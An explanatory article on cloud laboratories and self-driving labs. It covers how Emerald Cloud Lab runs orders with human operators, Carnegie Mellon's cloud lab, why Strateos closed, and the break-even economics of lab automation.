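# Cloud laboratories and self-driving labs as substitutes for human hands in experimental science

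## What are cloud laboratories and self-driving labs, and why might they replace hands?

A cloud laboratory is a central laboratory whose customers specify experiments in software and receive the data without visiting. A self-driving laboratory is an automated laboratory in which an algorithm uses each result to choose the next experiment. Both grew out of laboratory automation, the use of machines for the repetitive steps of chemistry and biology. Both have drawn new interest because language models can now plan experiments but need people or machines to carry them out.

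Most of that work is handling. To test whether a compound kills cultured cells, for example, somebody thaws a vial of cells, dilutes them and dispenses them into the 96 small wells of a plastic plate. They weigh the compound, which comes as a powder, dissolve it and add it to the wells at several concentrations. After the plate has spent two days in a warm incubator, they add a dye that marks the living cells, and a machine measures the colour in each well. A protocol is the full written procedure for an experiment, from starting materials to data, and each physical step in it is an operation. The work also includes many tasks that nobody writes down, such as unscrewing caps, refilling racks of pipette tips, spotting a bubble or freeing a jammed plate.

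Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, observed in the 1980s that it is far easier to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests than to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. His explanation was that evolution has refined seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, but abstract reasoning for very little time.

Bench work depends heavily on dexterity, which here means the ability to handle varied objects and materials by touch and sight, and to correct mistakes while doing so. Because robots have limited dexterity, an automated lab can redesign the work so that simple machines can do it, or keep people on site and have software direct them. Most labs do some of each, which is easy to miss from outside. Earlier in 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, OpenAI and the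 biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected the language model GPT-5 to an automated laboratory and tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures in six rounds. The cost of the ingredients for a benchmark protein fell from $698 to $422 per gram, though the lab still needed people to keep it running.

### The cloud laboratory

The name is an analogy with cloud computing, in which a customer rents processing power in a distant data centre and never touches the machine. Toby Blackburn, head of business development at the company Emerald Cloud Lab, credits Stephen Wolfram and Brian Frezza with coining it in 2012. Writing in the trade magazine Drug Discovery & Development, he set out five criteria that a "true" cloud lab must meet:

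1. Customers can run experiments remotely and on demand.
2. They control every detail of each experiment themselves, also on demand.
3. The lab has all the instruments that their daily work calls for. Blackburn puts this at about 250 instrument models for a pharmaceutical or biotechnology company.
4. The lab can do all the sample preparation, from microlitres to litres of liquid and from grams to kilograms of solid, in any container, with storage and with enclosures for hazardous or air-sensitive work.
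5. One software interface covers the whole lab, from writing the experiment to analysing the data.

Blackburn was describing what his employer sells, so a narrower competitor would naturally fail his test. The reasoning behind the third and fourth criteria is still sound. A customer who has to prepare samples by hand between instruments, or ship them elsewhere for a single missing measurement, loses most of the benefit of working remotely.

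None of the five criteria requires a robot. The customer must be able to order every operation through software, but a person could perform it. Blackburn nearly concedes this when he writes that automated liquid handling underpins the lab, while many other methods, "traditionally unfriendly to automation", move liquids and solids around the lab.

Other descriptions differ on how much automation the term implies. The trade site R&D World calls a cloud lab "fully automated". Emerald Cloud Lab's company page, *Transcend the LAB*, uses "fully software controlled" but only "highly automated". In Strachan (2023), *The Analytical Lab of 2050*, Emerald's co-founder D.J. Kleinbaum uses "semi-automated". Under a version of the criteria in Pharmaceutical Technology's *Accelerating Scientific Research Using the Cloud*, people should be needed only to move samples between storage and groups of linked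 machines. The Royal Society of Biology's *What are Cloud Labs?* notes that the labs still have staff. These are operators, employed to load, move and fix things on the software's instructions. "Semi-automated" is probably the safest of these descriptions, because Kleinbaum had the least reason to play down the automation.

US policy also has a definition of a cloud lab, in a White House Office of Science and Technology Policy framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA. The framework was issued so that sellers would check what a customer was buying and whether the customer was legitimate. It defined a cloud lab as a highly automated research laboratory with varied analytical and synthesis capabilities across the life sciences, which customers can operate remotely by specifying protocols in software (OSTP, 2024). It set no threshold for "highly automated" and hardly needed one, since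 it dealt with who might supply DNA. A cloud lab that does not sell DNA as a service counts under the framework as a customer, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *For Providers & Benchtop Manufacturers*. A presidential order of May 2025 called for the framework to be revised or replaced, and the White House has since released a National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*.

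A lab can be remote without being robotic. A contract research organisation is a company whose staff carry out experiments for paying clients. The client may live on another continent, and the chemist may do all the work by hand. Blackburn thinks a cloud lab differs from such a company because the customer controls the experiment by specifying it in detail, and the lab carries out that specification without negotiating each job. A cloud lab also differs from telerobotics, in which a person controls a robot's movements from a distance, because the customer sends a protocol instead of controlling the robot directly.

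According to R&D World, a cloud lab saves scientists from paying directly for equipment, upkeep and skilled technicians, and an annual subscription often costs less than one instrument. Cloud labs offer AI systems something more basic, a way to run experiments by writing code, which they can already do.

### The self-driving laboratory

Drug chemists describe their work as a cycle in which they design a molecule, make it, test it and analyse the results to design the next one. Automation can speed up the making and testing while people continue to do the designing. When the company Strateos opened a remote laboratory with the drug maker Eli Lilly, the announcement in R&D World promised the complete cycle in "closed-loop" form, meaning that synthesis and testing were on one platform. Drug discovery teams would still optimise the compounds.

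King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, reserves the term "self-driving laboratory" for a lab that selects, executes and analyses physical experiments autonomously "within a defined experimental domain". An automated lab qualifies only if the machine itself also interprets each result and chooses the next experiment.

A common way to make that choice is Bayesian optimisation. The program fits a statistical model to the results so far. For every untried recipe $x$ the model gives a predicted result $\mu(x)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(x)$, and the program picks the recipe with the highest value of

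$$\mu(x) + \beta\,\sigma(x).$$

The larger $\beta$ is, the more the search favours untried recipes over those close to the best one found so far. The lab then makes the chosen recipe, measures it, adds the result to the data and repeats. The calculation may take seconds, while making the recipe takes a day. The search covers only recipes that the lab can physically prepare. People set that range beforehand when they decide which chemicals to stock and which instruments to connect, and this is a large part of what "defined experimental domain" means in practice.

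In many highly automated labs, the robots make no decisions about the experiment. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (Le Houx, 2026) gives the example of a robotic sample changer that runs a fixed script at 100 cycles a second, which is highly automated but not autonomous. Le Houx writes that scripted runs are standard at high-throughput X-ray and neutron facilities, and that if a sample decays halfway through, the script keeps running and fills the disk with worthless data.

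King distinguishes the self-driving lab from two related kinds of system. An "agentic scientific system" plans and runs research on a computer, reading papers and writing code, and need not act on the physical world. An "AI Scientist" also forms and revises hypotheses, whereas a self-driving lab may only be searching for a better recipe. King holds that machines can already automate the individual components of science and that the remaining task is to integrate them. He also grants that human scientists are still more flexible and have better "tacit experimental understanding". These two claims are hard to reconcile if physical handling counts as a component of science, as it surely does in a laboratory.

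### The machines

Most laboratory robots are boxes that do one job. The most common is the liquid handler, a programmed machine that moves measured volumes of liquid between tubes and plates. A plate reader measures light or colour in each well. Incubators, centrifuges and sealers all exist in versions that a computer can control. These machines are fast and repeatable because their makers have narrowed the task. The plate has a standard outline and sits in a known position, and the program gives the height of every well. An engineer also has to set how quickly the machine draws up and releases each liquid, and settings that suit water will fail with a thick liquid such as glycerol.

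In the cell-killing test, a person or a robot arm has to carry the plate from the liquid handler to the incubator and, two days later, to the reader. The arm is usually a jointed industrial model, fixed to a bench or riding on a rail. Several instruments joined by an arm or track and run by one scheduling program make up a workcell. The scheduler stores the list of operations for every plate in progress and sets when each plate moves. It has to keep two plates from arriving at the reader together and make sure that a plate due for its dye at 48 hours does not wait until hour 50 behind somebody else's experiment.

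A workcell built this way could run most of the cell-killing test without help. The first steps are harder to automate because frozen vials, screw caps and a few milligrams of clinging powder vary from one case to the next, and a fixed program handles variation badly. People therefore tend to stock the workcell before a run and clear it afterwards, and they step in when a tip fails to attach or a tube clogs. An intervention is any physical or remote action that a person must take for an automated run to continue.

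A protocol also has a set-up cost, which is the labour and money needed to make it run on the robots for the first time. An engineer's week of tuning adds little to the cost of each run if the lab repeats the protocol ten thousand times, but for only five runs it can cost more than having somebody do the work by hand. Labs may therefore keep doing a protocol by hand even when the robots are well able to do it.

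### Levels of autonomy

Car makers grade automated driving from level 0, where the driver does everything, to level 5, where the car needs no driver. Several researchers have borrowed the idea for laboratories. Le Houx proposed one such scale for large shared facilities, where visiting scientists get the instrument for only two to four days. It is not a general standard, but it shows clearly what such scales measure.

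| Level | Name | Who carries out the steps | What interprets the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Manual | A person | A person |
| 1 | Scripted | The system | Nothing; fixed instructions run regardless |
| 2 | Reflexive | The system | Feedback on a simple signal, as in auto-focus |
| 3 | Heuristic | The system | Software that recognises features of the sample and targets them |
| 4 | Supervisory | The system | Software that plans across many samples, with a human veto |
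| 5 | Autonomous | The system | Software that forms hypotheses and updates the physical model |

The third column is the same from level 1 upwards. Each of these levels assumes that the system does the moving, and the differences between them concern decisions. Le Houx says explicitly that the scale measures the transfer of "cognitive load" and leaves out mechanical complexity.

Level 3 in Le Houx's account requires steering an experiment while it happens. The full loop of reading the detector, moving the data, interpreting it and driving the motors must take no more than a tenth of the time the sample takes to change. A crack growing at one micrometre per second, viewed at a resolution of 100 nanometres, advances that far in about 100 milliseconds, which leaves 10 milliseconds for the loop. Sending one 100-megabyte image over a standard fast network link takes about 80 milliseconds. Le Houx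 concludes that autonomy at these facilities is more a problem of high-performance computing than of robotics.

That may well be right for an X-ray beam aimed at a sample that somebody has already mounted, but it applies poorly to a chemistry or biology bench, and so does the comparison with cars. Motors can already work a car's steering, throttle and brakes, so most of the remaining problem is deciding how to use them, whereas much of the physical work in a laboratory is not motorized. In a hypothetical lab, an algorithm might generate hypotheses and pick 96 new mixtures every night without human input, while two technicians weigh the powders, load the plates and clear the jams. The lab's decisions would belong at level 5, but it would stop within a day if the technicians stayed at home. Le Houx places A-Lab, a robotic materials laboratory in California, at level 5 because its scientific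 loop ran without human supervision, but that grade does not indicate who filled the hoppers.

The number of human interventions per run measures more directly how far a laboratory replaces hands. So does protocol coverage, the share of a stated set of protocols that a laboratory can run from start to finish. A coverage figure means little unless readers know whether operators are allowed, since a lab with enough operators could run almost any protocol.

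### From early robots to remote labs

Scientists were building automatic devices for their own experiments by 1875, and in the early 1980s Masahide Sasaki opened what most histories count as the first fully automated laboratory, in Japan. These machines followed instructions. King dates the first direct control of laboratory equipment by an AI system to work by Jan Żytkow and colleagues in 1990. King's own robot scientist, Adam, followed in the 2000s and studied what the genes of baker's yeast do. Adam's software represented background biology and competing hypotheses as logical statements. It selected experiments that would distinguish between the hypotheses, ran them on laboratory robotics, interpreted the data and revised the probability of each hypothesis. King calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge this way. He has an interest in that claim because he built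 Adam, though many others have repeated it. Adam's successor, Eve, screened compounds for early drug discovery and relied more on efficient search than on explicit hypotheses. King regards Eve as the ancestor of today's self-driving labs. Remote commercial labs began separately, in start-ups. Transcriptic, which later became Strateos, began offering robotic experiments over the internet in 2012. Emerald Therapeutics, a young antiviral company, had written central software to manage its own instruments, and in 2014 it spun that system out as Emerald Cloud Lab and opened it to paying customers.

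## How does a cloud laboratory carry out an order, and who does the handwork?

Emerald Cloud Lab began in the San Francisco Bay Area, and some directories still place it there. According to Fast Company's *This cloud-based lab uses AI and robotics* (2024), the company moved in September 2023 to a new building in Austin, Texas, seven times the size of the old lab, with about 230 machines and room for 500 experiments at once. The company's website now gives an Austin address, and it hires its laboratory staff there, so customers almost certainly send their parcels to Austin.

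Suppose a chemist has made a compound and wants to know how pure it is. The usual method is high-performance liquid chromatography, or HPLC. A pump pushes the dissolved sample through a column, which is a narrow tube packed with fine particles. Each substance in the sample clings to the particles to a different degree, so the substances leave the column at different times. A detector at the far end shines light through the liquid and records a peak whenever something absorbs it. If the peaks have areas $A_1, A_2, \dots, A_n$ and the first belongs to the compound itself, then

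$$\text{purity} = \frac{A_1}{A_1 + A_2 + \dots + A_n}.$$

A main peak with an area of 980 and two small ones of 15 and 5 give a purity of 98 per cent. The formula is accurate only if all the substances absorb light about equally, and it leaves out any impurity that absorbs none. The chemist may therefore want a second type of detector, such as one that turns the liquid into a mist and measures how the droplets scatter light.

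### From the post to the queue

The chemist packs a vial and posts it to the lab, though some customers can have a manufacturer send materials there directly. Arias and Taylor, engineers at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh who moved part of their research to Emerald, describe ordering short strands of DNA this way in *Scientific Discovery at the Press of a Button*. When the parcel arrives, a person opens it (Emerald's robots still could not unwrap parcels in 2022) and enters the vial in the software's inventory, which records its contents and location.

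The chemist writes the experiment in Symbolic Lab Language, Emerald's own programming language for laboratory work, which extends a commercial language called Wolfram. Each kind of experiment is a function. In its shortest form the order is

`ExperimentHPLC[mySample]`

where `mySample` stands for the record of the vial. In Emerald Cloud Lab's *ExperimentHPLC*, the manual page for this function, the output is a protocol. The chemist therefore gets back a full procedure first, and the data follow once the lab has carried it out. Options go inside the brackets. The chemist can set the column, the temperature and the volume to inject, or add `CollectFractions -> True` to keep the separated liquids. The software fills in whatever the chemist leaves blank.

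Emerald told the Royal Society of Biology that customers need no coding experience, and that after about ten experiments a novice finds programming an experiment easier than doing it by hand. Arias and Taylor confirm that a beginner can prepare protocols without writing code, but found that more advanced use requires a much deeper knowledge of the language. Frezza and Kleinbaum's guide, *Emerald Cloud Lab & Symbolic Lab Language* (2026), is 1,192 pages long.

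Next, the software converts the function call into instructions for particular instruments, whose plumbing can limit what the customer can order. Chromatography often involves changing the mixture of two solvents during the run. On one of Emerald's machines, solvents A and C share a pipe, so the chemist cannot shift gradually from A to C and has to pair A with B or D. A chemist at the machine might re-plumb it, but a remote customer has to choose other solvents or another instrument. Emerald's manual lists at least 13 HPLC configurations.

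The software then places the order in a queue. Scheduling takes into account which instruments and reagents are free and what each sample needs, so an order may wait even when most of the lab is idle. Emerald Cloud Lab's records of HPLC orders include separate dates for joining the queue, starting and finishing. They also include a priority setting, which gives an order "dedicated operation for its entirety" and stops other protocols from interrupting it. Ordinary orders presumably do get interrupted when an operator switches to another job. So far, people have only packed and unpacked the vial, and software has done the rest.

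### On the laboratory floor

When the order reaches the front of the queue, a program gives an operator instructions on what to fetch and where to take it. In the California lab, operators pushed trolleys with screens that showed the next instruction. If the compound arrived as a powder, a person or machine must first weigh and dissolve it, and perhaps filter the solution. The run then follows the steps below. Emerald's manual gives the sequence of steps but not who performs them, so the second column is partly inferred from how these instruments work.

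| Step | Who or what probably acts |
|---|---|
| Bring the vial and the solvent bottles to the instrument | Operator |
| Cap the bottles with feed lines and draw air bubbles out of the lines with a syringe | Operator |
| Rinse the system with cleaning solution | Machine |
| Install the column | Operator |
| Bring the column to the right temperature and solvent mixture | Machine |
| Inject the sample | Machine |
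| Separate the substances and record the peaks | Machine |
| Rinse the column | Machine |
| Remove the column and put it away | Operator |
| Rinse the system again | Machine |

The machine's part of the work takes most of the time. Once an operator has loaded it, the machine can inject samples through the night, so a large batch needs very little handwork per sample. But the chemist in this example sent only one vial, which takes the operator about as much handling as it would have taken the chemist in their own lab.

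The instrument's readings go automatically to Emerald's online storage. Software files them with the sample's history, photographs of the solvent bottles before the run, and a log of the pressure in the building's nitrogen supply. The chemist measures the peaks with Emerald's analysis functions and decides whether 98 per cent is good enough. If a technical fault stops the run, the lab can run a replacement, and the software links it to the failed one.

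Used solvent flows into a waste container, which a person presumably has to empty. The Royal Society of Biology lists waste disposal and cleaning among the chores that customers hand over to the lab. The lab can also post material back to a customer who needs it for other work.

### What the operators do

Emerald Cloud Lab's job advertisements are the best public evidence about its staff. In *Laboratory Operator I, II, & III* (2026), the company looks for people who are comfortable in production, order fulfilment or manufacturing. They must follow detailed written instructions and be able to "handle and maneuver small components and parts". Operators stand for 12.5-hour day or night shifts and earn $20 to $26 an hour. Emerald trains them in laboratory work and safety, and prefers but does not require one to three years of experience in a laboratory or regulated factory. Most recruits start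 on contract, but applicants with two years of relevant experience or a relevant degree may start as permanent staff.

The company first employed scientists and laboratory technicians, but the job offered them too little creative work. It then found that former Amazon warehouse workers suited the job better. Brian Frezza, the company's co-founder, said in 2022 that it paid them twice what Amazon had.

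More specialised staff support the operators. Emerald Cloud Lab asks applicants for its Scientific Operations Engineer I posts to have at least five years' experience in a life-science or regulated setting. These engineers work on site, fixing bugs in the code, faults in the instruments' software and mistakes in equipment setup. One of the posts is for nights. The company has also advertised for trainers and a warehouse team lead.

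Emerald has therefore separated the scientific knowledge an experiment needs from the physical handling. The customer and the software supply most of the knowledge, engineers deal with the hard failures, and operators do the manual work and watch it carefully. This makes the handling fairly cheap. When a company can hire operators for $20 to $26 an hour, it has little reason to pay for a robot that installs chromatography columns unless it needs a great many installed.

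The advertisements also give a rough idea of how many operators there are. According to Emerald Cloud Lab's advertisement for an *Operations Team Lead*, the person hired guides 15 to 25 people alongside the shift manager on duty. If every shift in Austin is that size and four crews cover the week, the lab, which never closes, has 60 to 100 operators. A job site that carried the advertisement listed 168 employees for the whole company, but it also gave the headquarters as South San Francisco, so the figure may be old. At the lab's full capacity of 500 experiments in progress, a shift of 15 to 25 would mean one person for every 20 to 33 experiments. On an ordinary day there are probably fewer experiments per person.

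### Why the customer sees no hands

The chemist's code is the same whether a robot or a person installs the column. Programmers call this abstraction, meaning that someone using a function needs to know what goes in and what comes out, but not how the work gets done. Emerald Cloud Lab's website offers "both automated and manual techniques" and lists several that are hard to automate, including making stock solutions, handling solids and freeze-drying. Customers script these just as they would script a liquid handler. The software sends the operator an instruction and waits for a signal that the step is complete, much as it would with an instrument.

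Arias and Taylor call the arrangement "hybrid automation". People do the work where no automated version of a machine exists, or where two machines cannot work in the same system. This lets Emerald offer far more techniques than it could with robots alone. Strateos, its closest competitor, relied more on robot arms and conveyors and sold a narrower set of predefined workflows.

In its advertisements, Emerald promises scientists "the remote, automated execution of all standard biology and chemistry experiments". The execution is remote, but it is automated only if that word covers a person following a computer's instructions. In another advertisement, Emerald Cloud Lab's *IT Operations Engineer*, the company more accurately describes itself as "handling the manual completion of experiments".

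The claim of "all standard" experiments is too strong. On its website, Emerald Cloud Lab more carefully claims "nearly any *in vitro*" experiment, meaning work outside a living animal, and lists organic chemistry and synthetic chemistry as "coming soon". The gap may be closing, because the company's catalogue already includes a function for making peptides, which are short chains of amino acids, and the founders' book has a chapter on organic synthesis. Arias and Taylor, writing in early 2024 or shortly before, also found that the lab had no fluorescence microscopy, which biologists use every day to see where a labelled molecule is in a cell.

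Emerald Cloud Lab defends the word "automated" more carefully in its *Laboratory Operations Shift Manager* (2025), where it says that robots carry out "all scientifically relevant aspects" of an experiment and staff handle the "logistical aspects". This distinction is hard to maintain because mistakes in logistical work can spoil the results. An operator who fits a column badly may cause a leak that ruins the measurement, and one who swaps two vials can give the chemist a high purity figure for the wrong compound. Arias and Taylor report losing valuable samples, sometimes to software faults and sometimes to mishandling by operators.

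### Instruments, terms and prices

Emerald Cloud Lab now advertises over 200 instrument models. Besides HPLC, they include mass spectrometers, which weigh molecules; flow cytometers, which count and sort cells; and machines that copy DNA. The total may be slightly below the 250 or so in Blackburn's test for a true cloud lab, but the company has the customers he had in mind. According to Fast Company, seven of the ten largest pharmaceutical companies use it.

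Emerald checks each customer's order before running it. It sells subscriptions in "threads", each of which allows one experiment in progress at a time. In 2022, according to the Royal Society of Biology, three threads cost academic researchers about $24,000 a month, and the largest packages cost over $1 million a year. The company now offers academic packages, full subscriptions and facilities that it builds and runs for a client, but doesn't list prices beside them.

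At the 2022 rate, an academic group would pay $288,000 a year. If each thread finished one order a day, the group would get about 90 orders a month for around $270 each, which is reasonable for a complicated measurement. A group with one vial to test would still pay for the whole month. A basic HPLC machine also costs far less than a year's subscription, so subscribing to Emerald is cheaper than buying equipment only for customers who need many different instruments or very expensive ones.

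### Carnegie Mellon's cloud lab

Carnegie Mellon, where both of Emerald's founders studied, was the first university to commission a cloud lab. Its scientists had used Emerald's California lab during the pandemic, and one of them repeated years of doctoral experiments there in weeks. Castellanos (2021) reported in the Wall Street Journal that the university would pay $40 million for the new lab, which would have about 200 types of robotic machine. Rebecca Doerge, the dean of science, expected builders to finish it by the summer of 2022.

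They took much longer. Arias and Taylor expected the lab to start work in the spring of 2024, and Fast Company still described it as unopened that March. It probably opened later that year. CMU Cloud Lab's advertisement for technical staff, *Scientific Operations*, describes a round-the-clock facility with over 200 instruments in Pittsburgh's Bakery Square district. The lab used the same software as the Austin site, so either could run the same code.

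Doerge had expected about half a dozen technicians to run the lab around the clock. In January 2025, Emerald Cloud Lab advertised for a shift manager to supervise 5 to 10 people on a single shift. Four such crews would total 20 to 40 people. The listing describes the Carnegie Mellon lab but gives Austin as the workplace, so it is not entirely clear which site the figure applies to. Still, a lab that runs all week needs several people for every post on the floor, which is easy to overlook when planning one.

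Arias and Taylor give the fullest account by academic users, written before the Pittsburgh lab opened and based on their use of Emerald's own facilities. Their group makes DNA origami, in which many short strands fold a long strand of DNA into a designed shape as the mixture cools. Finding the right conditions takes a lot of repetitive mixing, which Emerald's lab was well suited to do. The lab could receive the strands, combine them with buffers (solutions that keep the acidity steady) from its own stock, and test the products in several ways, but it had to post them back for microscope imaging. The group planned to make most of its DNA origami there and shared its code so that others could repeat the work.

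Most of the trouble came from details that a researcher would normally adjust without much thought. The group wanted to sort DNA by size in an agarose gel, a slab of jelly through which an electric field pulls the molecules, using a buffer of their choice. They assumed the lab would allow this because the technique is so common in their field, but the instrument could not do it, and they had no way to improvise. Some of the heating and cooling programs they needed were also a problem. Emerald altered some functions at their request but was less willing to make large changes. For some procedures the lab had only one suitable machine, so ordering more experiments at once did not speed up the work.

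Arias and Taylor think that better technology will fix many faults but that the loss of flexibility is inherent. A lab that runs hundreds of techniques reliably for strangers has to standardise them, which leaves little room for workarounds. This seems right for a lab built on fixed functions, but it may not hold for every cloud lab, because an operator could in principle follow an unusual instruction. The obstacle would then be the set-up cost of writing and checking that instruction for one customer.

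Faults were harder to trace at Emerald than in an ordinary lab, where a researcher who gets a strange result suspects the chemistry or a handling mistake. At Emerald the cause could also be the customer's code, the company's software, a machine or an operator, and the customer can inspect only the code. Often neither the group nor Emerald's staff could find the cause. The group could then only repeat the experiment, more times than it would have needed to in its own lab, and hope that a rerun would show what was wrong.

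Arias and Taylor trace part of this difficulty to the checks that experienced researchers make out of habit, such as seeing that the liquid has left the pipette. In a cloud lab, these checks happen only if someone has written them into the procedure. Sensors can replace some of them. For example, a liquid handler can monitor the pressure in its pipettes to detect whether a transfer worked. For now, Arias and Taylor advise users to run more control experiments, and they consider previous bench experience almost essential.

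This is one group's account of an early version of the system, so it cannot show how often runs fail. The complaints are still fairly credible, because the group's own university was building one of these labs and the group remains enthusiastic about the idea. They ask cloud labs to publish benchmark and validation data, which would be stronger evidence than anecdotes.

Carnegie Mellon has since made its lab part of a larger project, the AI Science Foundry, which connects more than 80 robotically controlled instruments across two cloud labs. In July 2026, according to the university's announcement, *Carnegie Mellon's AI Science Foundry Selected by NSF*, the US National Science Foundation chose the Foundry for a national network of programmable laboratories, with up to $20 million over four years. Its first projects include polymers for data centres, pigments from microbes and aluminium alloys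 for aircraft engines. The announcement names no commercial partner, and it is unclear whether Emerald's software still runs the original lab. It is also unclear why the university now counts more than 80 instruments in two labs when the earlier figure was over 200 in one. The new count may exclude equipment that people load and operate, or the university may have changed the lab's equipment.

Engineers now write the instructions for each robot and instrument by hand. Carnegie Mellon University's *Connecting Autonomous Laboratories to Speed Scientific Advancement* describes software agents that would write them instead, practising on a virtual copy of the lab before using the real one. If this works, it should reduce the work of setting up a new protocol, but somebody would still have to unpack the samples and keep the machines stocked.

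## Why did Strateos close, and why are there so few cloud laboratories?

Strateos, which began as Transcriptic, tried to keep most of the work inside robotic enclosures, whereas Emerald pays operators to do whatever its machines cannot. Other companies now own the largest laboratory that Strateos ran. Only a handful of cloud labs take outside customers. Strateos does not appear to have explained publicly why it closed. The cost of setting up each new protocol, which every cloud lab faces, probably contributed.

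### From Transcriptic to Strateos

Max Hodak, who later co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink, founded Transcriptic in 2012. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Laboratories in the cloud*, the company built workcells enclosed in Plexiglas, each about the size of a parking space and holding about 20 devices. A robot on an overhead frame carried plates between devices. Computers received the orders and ran the machines. Some of Transcriptic's roughly 40 staff did the jobs that the workcells could not.

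To sign up, customers needed little more than a name, an email address, payment details and a commercial postal address. They could use a ready-made script for a standard experiment or have Transcriptic's staff help them write a new one. The Bulletin put the company's prices at about half those of a conventional contract research organisation. That comparison presumably excludes the time customers spent preparing and posting materials, a task some of them came to resent.

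In 2017 the robots moved 79 litres of liquid, mostly in tiny amounts, and carried out nearly 150,000 operations. That is about 400 operations a day, which is modest for a building full of robots unless each operation covered a whole plate.

Almost any business could open an account, but most clients were large pharmaceutical companies. Ginkgo Bioworks, which designs microbes for industry, signed a five-year agreement worth more than $10 million. According to Strateos' *News and Media*, Eli Lilly chose Transcriptic in July 2018 to oversee a robotic lab in San Diego. In June 2019 Transcriptic merged with 3Scan, which automated microscopy and tissue analysis, and the merged company took the name Strateos.

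### Lilly's laboratory in San Diego

The San Diego lab opened in January 2020. Eli Lilly and Strateos' announcement, *Eli Lilly and Company in Collaboration with Strateos, Inc* (2020), described it as the first cloud lab to integrate automated biology and chemistry. The lab covered 11,500 square feet and could make, purify and analyse compounds and test their biological effects. Eli Lilly also opened its own lab to new and existing Strateos customers.

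The $90 million often mentioned in reports of the lab was Lilly's 2017 investment in the whole Lilly Biotechnology Center in San Diego, according to Fierce Biotech's *Eli Lilly sells Life Sciences Studio lab to Arctoris*. The robotic lab was one part of the center, so it must have cost less.

In June 2021 Strateos raised $56.1 million in a round led by the venture firms DCVC and Lux Capital, with Lilly among the new investors. Strateos then had two labs, in Menlo Park and San Diego, with more than 200 instruments and a little over 14,000 square feet in total. If the two floor-area figures are comparable, about four fifths of the space was in Lilly's building. Strateos therefore relied on Lilly as its client, its host and a shareholder.

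A month later, Strateos launched software that let customers run their own laboratories, even those with no automation. It also kept its remote labs open. *Cloud labs and remote research aren't the future of science — they're here* (Ireland, 2022) described Emerald and Strateos as the first labs that in theory let anyone with a laptop and a credit card "pay and play".

In April 2023, Strateos announced that it would concentrate on designing and installing cloud labs at customers' own sites. It had just finished design projects worth millions of dollars for two of the 20 largest biopharmaceutical companies, and had reorganised its staff. That same month, Emerald planned to cut 30 jobs and close its San Francisco offices, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Digital biotech company cuts jobs, shuts down San Francisco offices*. Emerald said the only reason was that it could not find a suitable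 building in the Bay Area, and it later opened the larger lab in Austin.

Lilly's lab had left San Diego by September 2024. Arctoris (2024), a contract research organisation in Oxford, announced that it had bought most of the lab and moved it to England. The purchase included five biochemistry modules, one for testing large numbers of compounds and one for work with cells, and doubled the size of Arctoris's laboratory. SpiroChem bought the chemistry equipment.

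The robots evidently still had value, but their new owner uses them to run studies for clients, whereas Strateos let customers control the experiments. Lilly, meanwhile, was opening another shared laboratory in San Diego, which biotechnology companies rent and work in themselves.

### What is known about the closure

It is unclear when Strateos itself closed. Some later accounts say it folded in 2023. Others still described it in 2026 as running two labs in California, which cannot be right about San Diego because the equipment there had gone. The company was still trading in April 2023, when it said it was recruiting. In September 2024, Arctoris wrote that Strateos "was" the operator of Lilly's lab, but the past tense could mean only that the contract had ended. Strateos probably stopped running the San Diego lab between April 2023 and September 2024, and the company may have closed at the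 same time or somewhat later.

The only documented explanation, given in April 2023 and repeated in Outsourcing-Pharma's *Strateos shifts strategy to on-site cloud labs* (2023), is that customers increasingly wanted cloud labs on their own premises. That could explain why Strateos changed its business, but not why the new business also ended. A company whose hosted labs were short of work might also have described the change as a response to demand. The $10 million agreement and the design projects show that large companies would pay, but not whether the work was profitable.

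Everything else is informed guesswork, mostly from users and investors. Several automation engineers doubt that immature technology was the cause, since laboratory machines have changed little since Transcriptic's early years. Users complained more about the process of using the service than about the machines. Keoni Gandall, who later founded a laboratory robotics company, recalled having to buy an enzyme from a supplier, ship it to Transcriptic, pay to have it moved into a compatible tube and then write the rest of the procedure. By then, he said, he could have done the experiment himself. Brian Naughton, who used the service to make a protein in 2016, found it hard and sometimes expensive to tell his own mistakes from Transcriptic's. Arias and Taylor later had the same problem at Emerald.

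The investor Shelby Newsad thinks the early cloud labs offered too many kinds of experiment to make any one of them easy. The success of Plasmidsaurus gives her view some support. The company began by sequencing plasmids, the small rings of DNA that biologists use to carry genes, and has come to dominate that market. Customers mail in a tube and get the sequence back, without having to program anything or buy reagents.

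But breadth cannot be the whole explanation, because Emerald, with its operators, offers more techniques than Strateos did and has survived. Emerald also sells large subscriptions to customers it has dealt with individually, which bring in steadier income than small orders from strangers. The companies have not published enough to show whether Strateos failed because it lacked these advantages or for a more ordinary reason, such as a lost contract.

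### When a robot pays for itself

A simple calculation explains why a lab full of capable robots may still struggle to find work. Let $h$ be the cost of running a protocol once by hand, $r$ the cost of running it once on a robot, and $F$ the set-up cost. After $n$ runs, the work has cost $hn$ by hand or $F + rn$ by robot. The two are equal when

$$hn = F + rn, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n = \frac{F}{h-r}.$$

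Automation saves money only after that number of runs, and only if $r$ is less than $h$.

Suppose an automation engineer needs 40 hours to get a moderately complex protocol working. At $100 an hour, the set-up cost $F$ is $4,000. That adds $80 to the cost of each run if the lab runs the protocol 50 times, but only 40 cents if it runs it 10,000 times.

If a run costs $30 by hand and $5 by robot, the robot saves $25 a run and breaks even after 4,000 ÷ 25 = 160 runs. If better software cuts the engineer's work to one hour, $F$ falls to $100 and the robot breaks even after 4 runs.

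Interventions make the robot less attractive. An operator who earns $24 an hour and spends 15 minutes on each run adds $6 per run, which raises $r$ from $5 to $11. The last column of the table includes that cost, with fractions of a run rounded up.

| Engineer's time | Set-up cost | Runs to break even, no interventions | Runs to break even, 15 minutes of help per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | $4,000 | 160 | 211 |
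| 8 hours | $800 | 32 | 43 |
| 1 hour | $100 | 4 | 6 |

The result also depends on the cost of manual work. A university that relies on graduate students may count their time as nearly free. If it values manual work at $10 a run, the robot saves only $5 a run, and a $4,000 set-up takes 800 runs to repay.

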